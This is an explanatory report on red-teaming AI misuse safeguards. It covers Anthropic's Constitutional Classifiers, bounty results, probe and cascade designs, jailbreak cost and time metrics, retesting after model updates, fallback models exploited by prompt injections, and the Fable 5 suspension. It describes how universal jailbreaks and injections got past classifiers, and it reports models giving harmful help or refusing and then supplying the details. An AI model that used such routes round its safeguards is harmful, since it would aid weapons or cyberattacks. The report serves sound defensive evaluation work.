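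## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and repeated red-teaming

Sangfor's updates start once a threat has appeared in customers' traffic. For chemical or biological weapons that may be too late, so Anthropic pays outsiders to attack its safeguards and rebuilds them around what the attackers find. It has published results for several versions of one safeguard, Constitutional Classifiers, which give some idea of how long a good test result lasts.

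### The first version, January 2025

Constitutional Classifiers are named after the written rules used to generate their training data. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the rules permit explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, but block help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes requests and answers for every category, harmful and harmless. Anthropic translates and paraphrases these, rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, and adds ordinary harmless requests collected by contractors. To cover a new threat, the company edits the rules and regenerates the data.

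The first version had two classifiers, one for the user's request and one for the model's answer. After each token of the answer, the second classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and the system stopped the answer once the estimate passed a threshold.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 actively participated over two months. They tried to get the prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with a prize of up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from an unguarded model. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent about 4,700 hours (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417), so they describe the total as over 3,000 hours.

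None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and only nine answered more than six. One report seemed to succeed completely only because a software bug let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

Partial protection can help a lot if an attacker needs many answers. Suppose a project has N steps, and the attacker gets a good enough answer to each with probability q. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all of them is qᴺ. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. Using that result as q = 0.6, the chance of getting through ten steps is about 0.6%. But real steps vary in difficulty. Over 30 reports succeeded on the easiest of the ten questions, compared with four on the hardest. An attacker with some training may also need help with only two or three steps.

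The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a usable product. Sharma and colleagues built an improved version with more harmless categories in its rules, new thresholds and a smaller underlying model. Compared with the unguarded model, this version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computation. In automated tests, it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

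The 3,000 hours of red-teaming tested the prototype, but the 0.38-point increase in refusals was measured on the improved version. That version had not been through the bounty programme, and its rules covered only chemical weapons. The increase amounts to about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, too few to be statistically significant. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, the false positive rate was about 1.74%. This is far below 44%, but it would still mean 174,000 wrongly refused exchanges a day in the hypothetical service.

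### A week of public attacks

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was protected by classifiers aimed at chemical weapons. The challenge had eight levels, each with one question. Nearly 14,000 people tried it, and 339 passed at least one level. Together, those 339 had more than 300,000 interactions with the system and spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it.

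Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline one, which needed substantial changes for some of the questions. The other two got the model to answer every question, but no single method of theirs worked for all of them. Anthropic paid the four participants a total of $55,000.

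The successful participants had used several different approaches, so patching one would have left others open. Anthropic also learned that its grading needed improvement. The grader, a version of Claude, refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for the fourth question. A second grading attempt would have changed the result for 0.26% of all submissions. Most users asked again after a refusal, but a test that runs unattended could record the refusal as a successful defence.

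The participants had two advantages over a real attacker. They learned immediately from the grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal service it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and patched any weaknesses it found. Unlike a real attacker, however, the participants had a deadline of one week, and the first complete successes came just before it.

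### What a clean round proves

Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that they find none in T hours is then

P(none) = e^(−λT).

The public challenge produced one clear universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If that is the true rate, testers would have a 44% chance of finding none in 3,000 hours. The prototype and the safeguard in the public challenge could therefore be equally strong, even though testers found no universal jailbreak in the first and found one in the second a few weeks later. The prototype was probably stronger, though, because it had a very high refusal rate.

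If T hours of red-teaming produce no universal jailbreak, the true rate λ could still be as high as about 3/T per hour, at 95% confidence. After 3,000 hours without a success, for example, the rate could still be one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. At that rate, the 3,700 hours that the public challenge collected in a single week would produce more than three on average. To show that a universal jailbreak takes more than 10,000 hours on average, an operator would need about 30,000 hours of testing without a success.

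Even this overstates how well the safeguard works, because the rate isn't constant. Testers learn from each other's failures, and attackers can build on published research. Once someone posts a working jailbreak, others can use it without spending hours finding their own.

A red-teaming round that finds nothing is also evidence only about the kinds of attack the testers were looking for. Before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on a bug bounty and found no universal jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek. By the same rule, that result is consistent with a rate of up to three universal jailbreaks per 1,000 hours. The report that led to the model's suspension days after launch concerned a narrower cybersecurity jailbreak, which a search for universal ones could easily have missed.

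### Reading both sides of the conversation

Further testing of the two-classifier design, which judged requests and answers separately, found attacks in which the harm was hard to recognise unless the two were read together. Some of these attacks also made the guarded model much less capable. Cunningham and colleagues report that under two of them, Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. They found this only slightly reassuring, because the gap between the two results suggested that attackers could find methods that reduce capability less. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) also cites newer research in which the loss of capability disappears as models become more capable.

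Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier, which checks the answer alongside the request, in small batches as the model writes it. The exchange classifier was more robust than the old pair but used 50% more computation, because a larger model now had to read the answers.

To save money they turned to a cascade, in which a cheap classifier reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. If the expensive classifier costs c per exchange, the cheap one cost about c/3 and escalated about 10% of traffic. The average cost per exchange was therefore

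c/3 + 0.1c ≈ 0.43c.

Escalation doesn't interrupt the user, so the first stage can have a higher false positive rate than would be acceptable if it blocked anything. Its misses are more serious, because the second stage checks only what the first flags. If the first stage catches 90% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches only 85.5%. The team therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming.

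About three quarters of the cascade's cost still came from its first stage, so that was the obvious part to replace.

### Probes, and why two kinds of classifier are better than one

A linear probe multiplies the numbers in the model's activations by learned weights and adds the results to get a score. A score above zero means harm is more likely than not. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of the open model Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

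A single high score can stop an answer while it is streaming, so a probe that occasionally gives a harmless word a high score would interrupt answers for many harmless users. During training, the team averaged each score over 16 tokens. If 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 5, the average is about −3.4, so the one high score doesn't cause a problem.

Training also had to deal with labels that describe whole exchanges. Imagine two exchanges that begin with the same harmless paragraph, after which only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate throughout the shared paragraph, because half the examples containing it have the label "harmful". The team instead gave each position t a weight based on its averaged score z:

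weight at t = exp(z_t) / (sum of exp(z) over all positions).

With scores of −4, −4 and 3, the third position gets 99.8% of the weight. The probe can therefore score a harmless beginning low without penalty, even if the exchange later turns harmful. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange also gets a large weight, so training discourages such alarms.

The final system runs such a probe on all traffic to the guarded model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and escalates about 5.5% of exchanges. A classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 then reads the escalated exchange, and the system combines both scores:

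final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.25. With a hypothetical blocking threshold of 0, the answer would continue, although the probe alone would have stopped it.

The combination works because the probe reads the model's activations, while the small classifier reads the text. The probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. On about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data, the probe and the small classifier together missed fewer attacks than either did alone, and fewer than a pair of text classifiers. The team chose the weights for these comparisons on the same test set, which slightly inflates the combinations' results, but equal weights did almost as well. The probe by itself flagged more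 harmless science questions, and it works only with the model it was trained on.

### Four systems under attack

Cunningham and colleagues had human red-teamers test four systems, including their own rebuild of the old design. They counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

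| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Computation (old design = 100) | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 0.01871 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.00885 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.00878 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.00505 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

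Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. Nobody in the programme found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions at half detail, whereas four jailbreaks had done so against the old design.

The apparently steady fall in the vulnerability rate is based on small numbers of vulnerabilities. If the final system had been as weak as the old one, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer systems together give firmer evidence, with 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries against 13 in 695,000 for the old design. A difference that large in the new systems' favour would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. This is good reason to think the newer designs are stronger as a group, but there is little evidence about which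 of them is strongest.

Anthropic also changed the test before the rounds on the two-stage systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top prize to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with their scoring guides. The guarded model changed too. Some of these changes probably made the later rounds harder for the safeguard, so the improvement may be larger than the table suggests, but nobody can separate the effects.

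The saving in computation is much clearer. The final system uses about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier alone, which is the baseline for Cunningham and colleagues' headline figure, and about 29 times less than the old design. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4's traffic.

Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original classifiers' 0.38%. But a rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073% of live traffic, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Most of the drop therefore seems to have come from better training data and thresholds rather than the new architecture.

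The cascade also faced a harder test than the bounty programme. Expert red-teamers working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks in the two-stage system, using automated tools and substantial effort. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated attack had succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers. It advised operators to look for suspicious patterns across many requests as well as judging each request alone.

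### Hours to a jailbreak

A count of successful jailbreaks depends on how many people try, so another option is to measure how long an expert needs to find one. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's red team needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one system and over 7 hours in the other, about 40 times as long. It found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

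Xander Davies, who presented the work for the institute, called time to attack a "pretty rough metric". Two systems are weak evidence of a trend, and the time depends on what the attacker already knows. The team needed only 10 minutes for one system because it could use an attack that was already public, while it spent 7 hours developing a new attack for the other. If someone publishes the new attack, the time needed for the second system may suddenly drop from 7 hours to 10 minutes, even though its safeguards haven't changed.

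The number of hours a red team needs to break a model's safeguards also applies only to the kind of misuse it tested. For one model, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful categories. Among recent models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes to break and others about 5 hours. Davies attributes the gains in robustness mainly to companies' investment in particular safeguards. In the institute's data, more capable models were only slightly harder to attack, and capability explained about 10% of the variation in robustness.

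An operator could still compare versions of its own safeguard by how many hours each takes to break, provided that the same team attacks the same category with the same information. But the team gets better with practice, so a safeguard that takes 7 hours to break in two consecutive years has probably improved.

### Dollars to a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, automated the attacks to try to keep the attacker's skill from affecting the measurement. In July 2026 Timm and colleagues published results for four companies' flagship models. They built 1,000 attacks by randomly combining known components, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. They called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

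Running every attack on all 360 requests would have cost too much, so the researchers filtered the attacks in stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests per area. If at least half succeeded, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if at least half of those succeeded, on the full set of 72 for that area.

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
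|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The cost depends mainly on the price of each attempt and the number of attempts needed per success, about 16 for Grok 4.5 and 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Attempts on the other two models never succeeded, so Timm and colleagues could give only a statistical lower bound on the cost. The true cost could be far higher, or no such jailbreak may exist among the combinations they sampled from.

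Grading errors are too small to explain a difference of more than a hundredfold. In a sample of 600 answers that people also labelled, the automated grader missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. The dollar amounts are less reliable because they assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and someone starting from nothing would pay more.

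Timm and colleagues also fixed all the attacks in advance. They left out methods that adapt to the model's responses. Such methods are more expensive but can work better against strong safeguards. FAR.AI calls its leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health" in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). For example, GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 attacks, even though the UK AI Security Institute had found universal cyber jailbreaks in it before launch. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* also mentions a universal jailbreak that got the same model to help with cyberattacks.

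A cheap automated test like this is most useful for showing that a safeguard is weak. If $58 is enough to break it, the operator doesn't need to pay experts for thousands of hours of testing to find that out. If the safeguard passes, the expensive testing is worth doing.

### What should start a new round

Anthropic has mostly tested its classifiers when something changed rather than on fixed dates. In May 2025 it ran a bug bounty on an unreleased version of the classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Four days after the scheduled end, it moved the participants to another programme on the new Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic (2025).

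FAR.AI's results support retesting safeguards on each new model, even when the company has improved them. Ten of the expert attacks were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more, so an operator that retested only biology would have seen only the improvement.

A new attack calls for a quick, narrow round of red-teaming, in which testers try variations on the reported jailbreak and run the usual checks for regressions. To learn of new attacks sooner, Anthropic has a programme on the bug bounty platform HackerOne where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks for Fable 5. The programme works like a continuous round, but it reaches only people willing to report what they find.

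Policy changes are easier to overlook because they can seem purely administrative. When Anthropic rewrote the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier to exempt more harmless uses, it also determined which requests attackers would try to imitate. Old jailbreak tests can't show whether the new exemptions are safe, since nobody designed them to test those exemptions. Anthropic says that making these classifiers robust to jailbreaks takes further research and testing beyond getting the boundary right. A loosened rule needs its own red-teaming, preferably by people who know enough biology to tell a harmless request from a disguised harmful one.

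Scheduled red-teaming is needed for periods when the operator changes nothing. Davies says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks every time defenders have made progress, and an operator can't count on hearing about such attacks from anyone else. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying on automated tests alone can produce a classifier fitted to a limited set of test cases, and they recommend periodic human red-teaming as well.

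None of this evidence shows how often red-teaming should be repeated, but prize money is a weak reason to do it rarely. Anthropic paid $95,000 in its first bounty programme, or about $20 for each estimated hour of testing, and the public challenge cost about $15 an hour. Most participants earned nothing because only those who got answers won prizes. These figures exclude staff time to run the programme and read the reports, and skilled testers may lose interest if they keep failing.

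Ordinary software releases should also trigger a test. The 128-token bug was in the software around the classifier, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that such bugs can work as jailbreaks even when the classifier is sound.

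## Safeguards when the underlying model is replaced

Operators also need to retest their safeguards when they replace the model, because the same classifiers can protect the new model less well than the old one. Operators now replace models every few months. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 on September 1 and Fable 5.2 on November 9. Smaller updates come in between. The OpenAI *Deployment safety* page lists an October 2026 update to two GPT-6 models and a further addendum for one of them, dated October 29.

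### What changes around an unchanged classifier

Refusal training is part of the model, so each new model has its own refusal behavior. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes a test in which the company sent harmful requests in seven languages to several models without their classifiers. Fable 5 gave some harmful help in 3.06% of cases and Fable 5.1 in 5.33%. The rates were 0.46% and 0.47% on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, where the company adds a system prompt (standing instructions that include safety rules). Developers who called the model without such instructions got one that gave harmful help about three quarters more often, a change that users of the chat service would not have noticed.

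When a new model refuses fewer harmful requests, the classifiers have to catch more of them. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. Yet without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 handled long conversations about biological weapons worse than Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with looser safeguards for vetted users. Anthropic says the system prompt and its production safeguards helped make up for this.

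New models can also phrase their answers differently. Fable 5.1 sometimes declined a request and then gave practical details close to what the user had asked for. Anthropic had seen this in earlier models too, and many of the answers discouraged the harmful act. Still, a classifier trained mostly on answers that either refuse or comply might label such an answer harmless because it opens with a refusal.

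Each harmful request that safeguards miss is also more dangerous when the model is more capable. Mythos 5.1 found software flaws about as often as Mythos 5 in one of Anthropic's tests, but it was better at exploiting them. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, it built a working exploit in 98% of trials, compared with 88% for Mythos 5. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed a simulated attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5.

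Let m be the share of harmful requests that the safeguards miss and s the chance that the model completes the harmful task once it tries. An attack succeeds with probability m × s. If m is 5% and a new model raises s from 0.2 to 0.7, that probability rises from 1% to 3.5%. The operator would have to cut m to about 1.4% to bring it back to 1%. Ten attempts are too few to measure s well, but the calculation shows why keeping the same miss rate may be too low a standard for a new model. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers because of the model's greater capabilities.

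### Probes need new training

Probes depend on the model more directly than other classifiers do, because they read its activations. Suppose a model represents each exchange with two numbers, and the first is about 4 for harmful exchanges and 0 for harmless ones. A probe could flag any exchange whose first number is above 2. In the next model, the first number might indicate computer code and the second might indicate harm. Harmful prose would then be (0, 4) and harmless code would be (4, 0), so the old probe would miss the harmful prose and flag the harmless code.

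If the new model had the same number of activations as the old one, the software would report no error when the old probe ran on it, even if the probe no longer worked. If the number were different, the probe would probably fail to run, which is safer because someone would notice. A new version that the company made by training the old model further is an awkward case, because its activations may still resemble the old ones enough for the probe to work on some subjects and fail on others.

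An operator can still run the labelled exchanges through the new model, record the activations and train a new probe on the same labels. The operator should also have the new model write fresh answers, since users will see its answers rather than the old model's. Tehabsim and colleagues found that the same detector can have very different false positive rates on different models, so the operator also needs to reset the threshold.

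OpenAI trained new probes for GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper Terra, and kept an updated version of GPT-5.5's topic classifier, which does not use activations. A conversation gets closer checking if either the probe or the classifier flags it. This is a sensible way to introduce a new probe, because the classifier can catch some conversations the probe misses. Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model, has only the topic classifier, so a good test result for Sol is weak evidence about Luna's safeguards.

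### From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model works as an agent. OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final configuration worked because the version it received was misconfigured.

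OpenAI says the launch configuration blocked all the serious cyber and biology jailbreaks that it had verified from other outside red-teamers, but it does not say the same about the institute's jailbreak.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July with cyber safeguards for Sol that blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before. The institute still found universal jailbreaks that worked in long agent tasks. These seemed to leave the model's abilities intact, whereas some earlier jailbreaks had made Claude Opus 4 much less capable.

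OpenAI tested its safeguards with the best universal jailbreak from its own automated search. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10%. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and repeated the attack, the jailbroken model solved none.

This retest shows that OpenAI had closed one known gap. OpenAI also says it fixed everything that four private red-teaming organisations found before launch. It worked on fixing the institute's jailbreaks too, but does not report that the institute retested the launch configuration. So for both models, OpenAI checked known attacks after its fixes but reports no independent search for new attacks on exactly what it released.

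The biology refusals of the same models show how an average can hide a regression. OpenAI tested the models without their classifiers on three groups of requests. These are the shares of requests that each model handled correctly, with a simple average added:

| Biology requests | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe: no unsafe answer | 96.1% | 95.8% | 94.3% |
| Dual use: no unsafe answer | 95.5% | 92.6% | 91.1% |
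| Harmless: no needless refusal | 69.6% | 91.7% | 98.9% |
| Average | 87.1% | 93.4% | 94.8% |

The average rose with both updates, but only because the models refused fewer harmless requests. Over the two updates, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 3.9% to 5.7% for severe requests and from 4.5% to 8.9% for dual-use requests.

The second update, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, was an improvement overall only if an unsafe answer is less than 2.4 times as bad as a needless refusal. Scores fell 1.5 points in each of the two harmful groups and rose 7.2 points in the harmless group, and 7.2 divided by the combined loss of 3.0 is 2.4. Few people would set the ratio that low for severe biology requests. OpenAI calls the result a slight safety regression and relies on its classifiers to stop many of the unsafe answers. Some of the 1.5-point drop may be chance, since OpenAI does not give the number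 of requests in each group.

### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 compares it with Fable 5 on several kinds of test. Most of the attacks in the table below are prompt injections, in which an outsider hides an instruction in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. The agent's user is the victim of these attacks, not the attacker as in a misuse jailbreak. The injection tests included the fallback to older models but not Anthropic's additional probes for hidden instructions.

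| Test | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, direct access: some harmful help | 3.06% | 5.33% |
| Harmful requests, claude.ai: some harmful help | 0.46% | 0.47% |
| Harmless requests, claude.ai: refused | 0.59% | 0.34% |
| Injection benchmark: success within 15 attempts | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Injection in coding, older automated attacker | 9.70% | 9.26% |
| Injection in coding, stronger automated attacker | 86.87% | 56.87% |
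| Injection while operating a computer | 2.50% | 0.07% |
| Injection while browsing the web | 6.04% | 2.64% |

The new version was better or about the same on every test except refusals without a system prompt. The two coding rows use the same 40 scenarios, so the difference between them shows how much a result can depend on the attacker.

The evidence on cyber misuse is less precise. Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged every harmful example in Anthropic's coverage test, so the test can no longer measure improvement. Anthropic also used an automated attacker that gets 400 calls to the model for each task and is told when the safeguards block it. The two versions were about equally robust against this attacker.

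Outside testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests. They found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Four sessions ended with a working exploit, each time because a second, weaker model supplied the critical parts. By the rule used earlier for clean red-teaming rounds, 74 hours without a universal jailbreak is still consistent with testers finding one every 25 hours on average.

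Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the next version, with one underlying model and stronger cyber and biology safeguards on Fable. The figures for 5.1 can't be assumed to hold for 5.2, because the model's behaviour and activations may both have changed. Anthropic also lowered the price, so the same number of attempts would cost an attacker less even if Fable 5.2 were as hard to break as Fable 5.1.

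### The fallback model as the weak point

When Fable 5.1's classifiers flag a request, an older model usually answers it. Opus 4.8 handles cybersecurity and Opus 5 handles biology. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, wrote that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests ran on the fallback model. Anthropic's figures support this for the two coding tests but not for the other three:

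| Injection test | Successes on a fallback model | Successes on Fable 5.1 itself |
|---|---|---|
| Injection benchmark | 1 | 4 |
| Coding, older attacker | all | 0 in 369 requests |
| Coding, stronger attacker | all | 0 in 2,826 requests |
| Operating a computer | 1 | 1 |
| Browsing the web | 21 | 8 |

So Fable 5.1 itself failed 13 times. Paddo also misattributes the browsing figures to the computer-use test. But the fallback was a weak point in some settings. In the browsing test, the session fell back to Opus 4.8 in about 120 of 1,100 attempts, and 20 of those attacks succeeded (about 17%). In about 920 attempts there was no fallback, and eight succeeded (about 0.9%). On the benchmark, by contrast, attacks succeeded equally rarely with and without a fallback.

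The comparison is a little unfair to Opus 4.8. It gets the requests that the classifiers flag, which may contain stronger attacks, so Fable 5.1 might have failed on some of them too. The browsing attacks were also first developed against Opus 4.7, and the older coding attacker had trained on earlier Claude models, so both may work better against Opus 4.8 than against a newer model. But real attackers have also had more time to study an older model, so this part of the weakness may be just as real outside the test.

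The success rate for the whole system is

f × b + (1 − f) × d,

where f is the share of attacks that go to the fallback model, b is the success rate there and d is the success rate against the main model. With the older coding attacker, f was 95%, b was 9.77% and d was zero, which gives about 9.3%. Making Fable 5.1 more robust couldn't have improved this result, because d was already zero. Halving b would have halved it.

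Reducing f can also help. Fable 5.1 resisted the stronger coding attacker better than Fable 5 did, and Anthropic attributes nearly all of the difference to the fallback. Cyber classifiers that interrupt harmless work less often may therefore also protect users from injections, since they hand fewer tasks to a weaker model. Anthropic's probes for hidden instructions also cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%.

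Fallback makes more sense against deliberate misuse, because an attacker whose request goes to Opus 4.8 gets help from a less capable model. The classifiers fired consistently across Anthropic's cyber capability tests, so the company concluded that Fable 5.1 gave users no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 did. But an older model may answer a request that the newer one would have refused, which is why Fable 5.1 with fallbacks scored slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 alone in Anthropic's automated behaviour tests.

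This gap can appear even when the fallback model doesn't change. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it rated Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 as similar on a measure of misaligned behaviour that includes cooperating with misuse. Mythos 5.1 then scored better than Mythos 5, while Opus 4.8 did not change. Operators should therefore check at every update whether the old fallback is still good enough.

Tests need to follow the user's message through the whole route, including the classifiers, the switch to the older fallback model and that model's answer, rather than cover only the main model. They also need to continue for several turns after that answer, because the fallback model may keep handling the conversation.

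### A regression test for a model update

The operator first needs to freeze exactly what users will get, including the model version, system prompts, reasoning settings, classifiers, thresholds and fallback models. Small differences can spoil a test. Gray Swan, the company that supplied Anthropic's automated coding attacker, found that some runs it had labelled "without thinking" for earlier system cards had used thinking because a default setting had changed. Fable 5.1 also scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of hard technical tasks. Anthropic, as quoted by paddo, said this was because "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards" had intervened. The published score therefore seems to reflect older safeguards than the ones customers received.

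Next, the operator runs every stored attack on both the old and the new system. It should first remove any requests that the rules now allow. Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities in source code, for instance, which Fable 5's safeguards blocked, so an old test could count permitted answers as failures. The operator then compares the results group by group. Here is an invented example:

| Language of the attack | Attacks | Old system lets through | New system lets through |
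|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,800 | 90 (5%) | 36 (2%) |
| Hindi | 200 | 10 (5%) | 40 (20%) |
| All | 2,000 | 100 (5%) | 76 (3.8%) |

The overall result improves by about a quarter, but four times as many of the Hindi attacks now succeed. Attackers can choose the language, so a determined one can get the 20% success rate by using Hindi. The operator should reject this update and read the Hindi attacks that only the new system lets through, of which there must be at least 30. Each group also has to include enough attacks to show a difference. With 20 Hindi attacks instead of 200, the number that succeed would rise from one to four, which could easily be chance.

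New models tend to do better against stored attacks because people developed those attacks against older models. Anthropic notes that models targeted in Gray Swan's public competitions usually do worse on the resulting benchmark, so it reports results only for models that were not targeted. A stronger attacker can also reverse the ranking of two models. The older coding attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 and 9.26% against Fable 5.1, while the stronger one succeeded in 90.93% and 56.87%, respectively. The operator therefore also needs human or automated attackers that adapt to the new system.

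If the operator improves the test, it should run the improved version on the old model too. When Anthropic added new tasks and a newer grader to its cyber misuse test, it ran the updated test on both the old and new models, eight times each. After GPT-5.5's release, OpenAI changed its method for simulating a model's deployment, so it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts against what had happened.

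The test also needs harmless requests from people's real work, including work that only resembles something dangerous. According to paddo, Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards interrupted some Terminal-Bench tasks, even though the tasks involve subjects unrelated to cybersecurity, such as physics simulation and formal proofs. A test with only everyday questions could have missed these interruptions.

Each product also needs its own test results. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of automated injection attacks in direct chat but on 3.77% of those hidden in material an agent processed. The smaller Terra and Luna models did slightly better than Sol on the hidden attacks, so testing only Sol, the flagship, would not have given accurate figures for them.

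If any of these tests leads to a fix, the fixed system needs testing again, because the earlier results apply to the old version. Automated tests are easy enough to rerun in full. The outside red-teamers also need some time with the fixed version, so the operator has to stop making changes a few days before launch or accept a delay. Changes after launch require new tests too. For example, Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguard against help with developing advanced language models so that flagged requests fell back to an Opus model, and then revised the system card. Because this changed which model answered those requests, the new route needed testing.

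## The Claude Fable 5 suspension and the handling of reported jailbreaks

Three days after Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, the US government restricted the model because of a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic took it offline worldwide for 19 days. The company and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious the report was. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale and opened a public channel for reports of cyber jailbreaks.

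### From launch to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5, the version for general use, had the strongest safeguards the company had applied to date. In the month before launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, who use it to defend computer systems.

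Within days, US officials learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the models. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes this as the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model. It adds that the department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic's own timeline does not mention this.

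The order took effect at once. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, including the partners who were using Mythos 5 for defence. Anthropic's senior safety staff reportedly went to Washington to meet the department. After reading an Axios article on the talks, the blogger Simon Willison was not optimistic that the models would return quickly. According to Axios, one option was for Anthropic to make sure nobody could jailbreak its models, though this might be impossible.

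On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### The dispute over how serious the finding was

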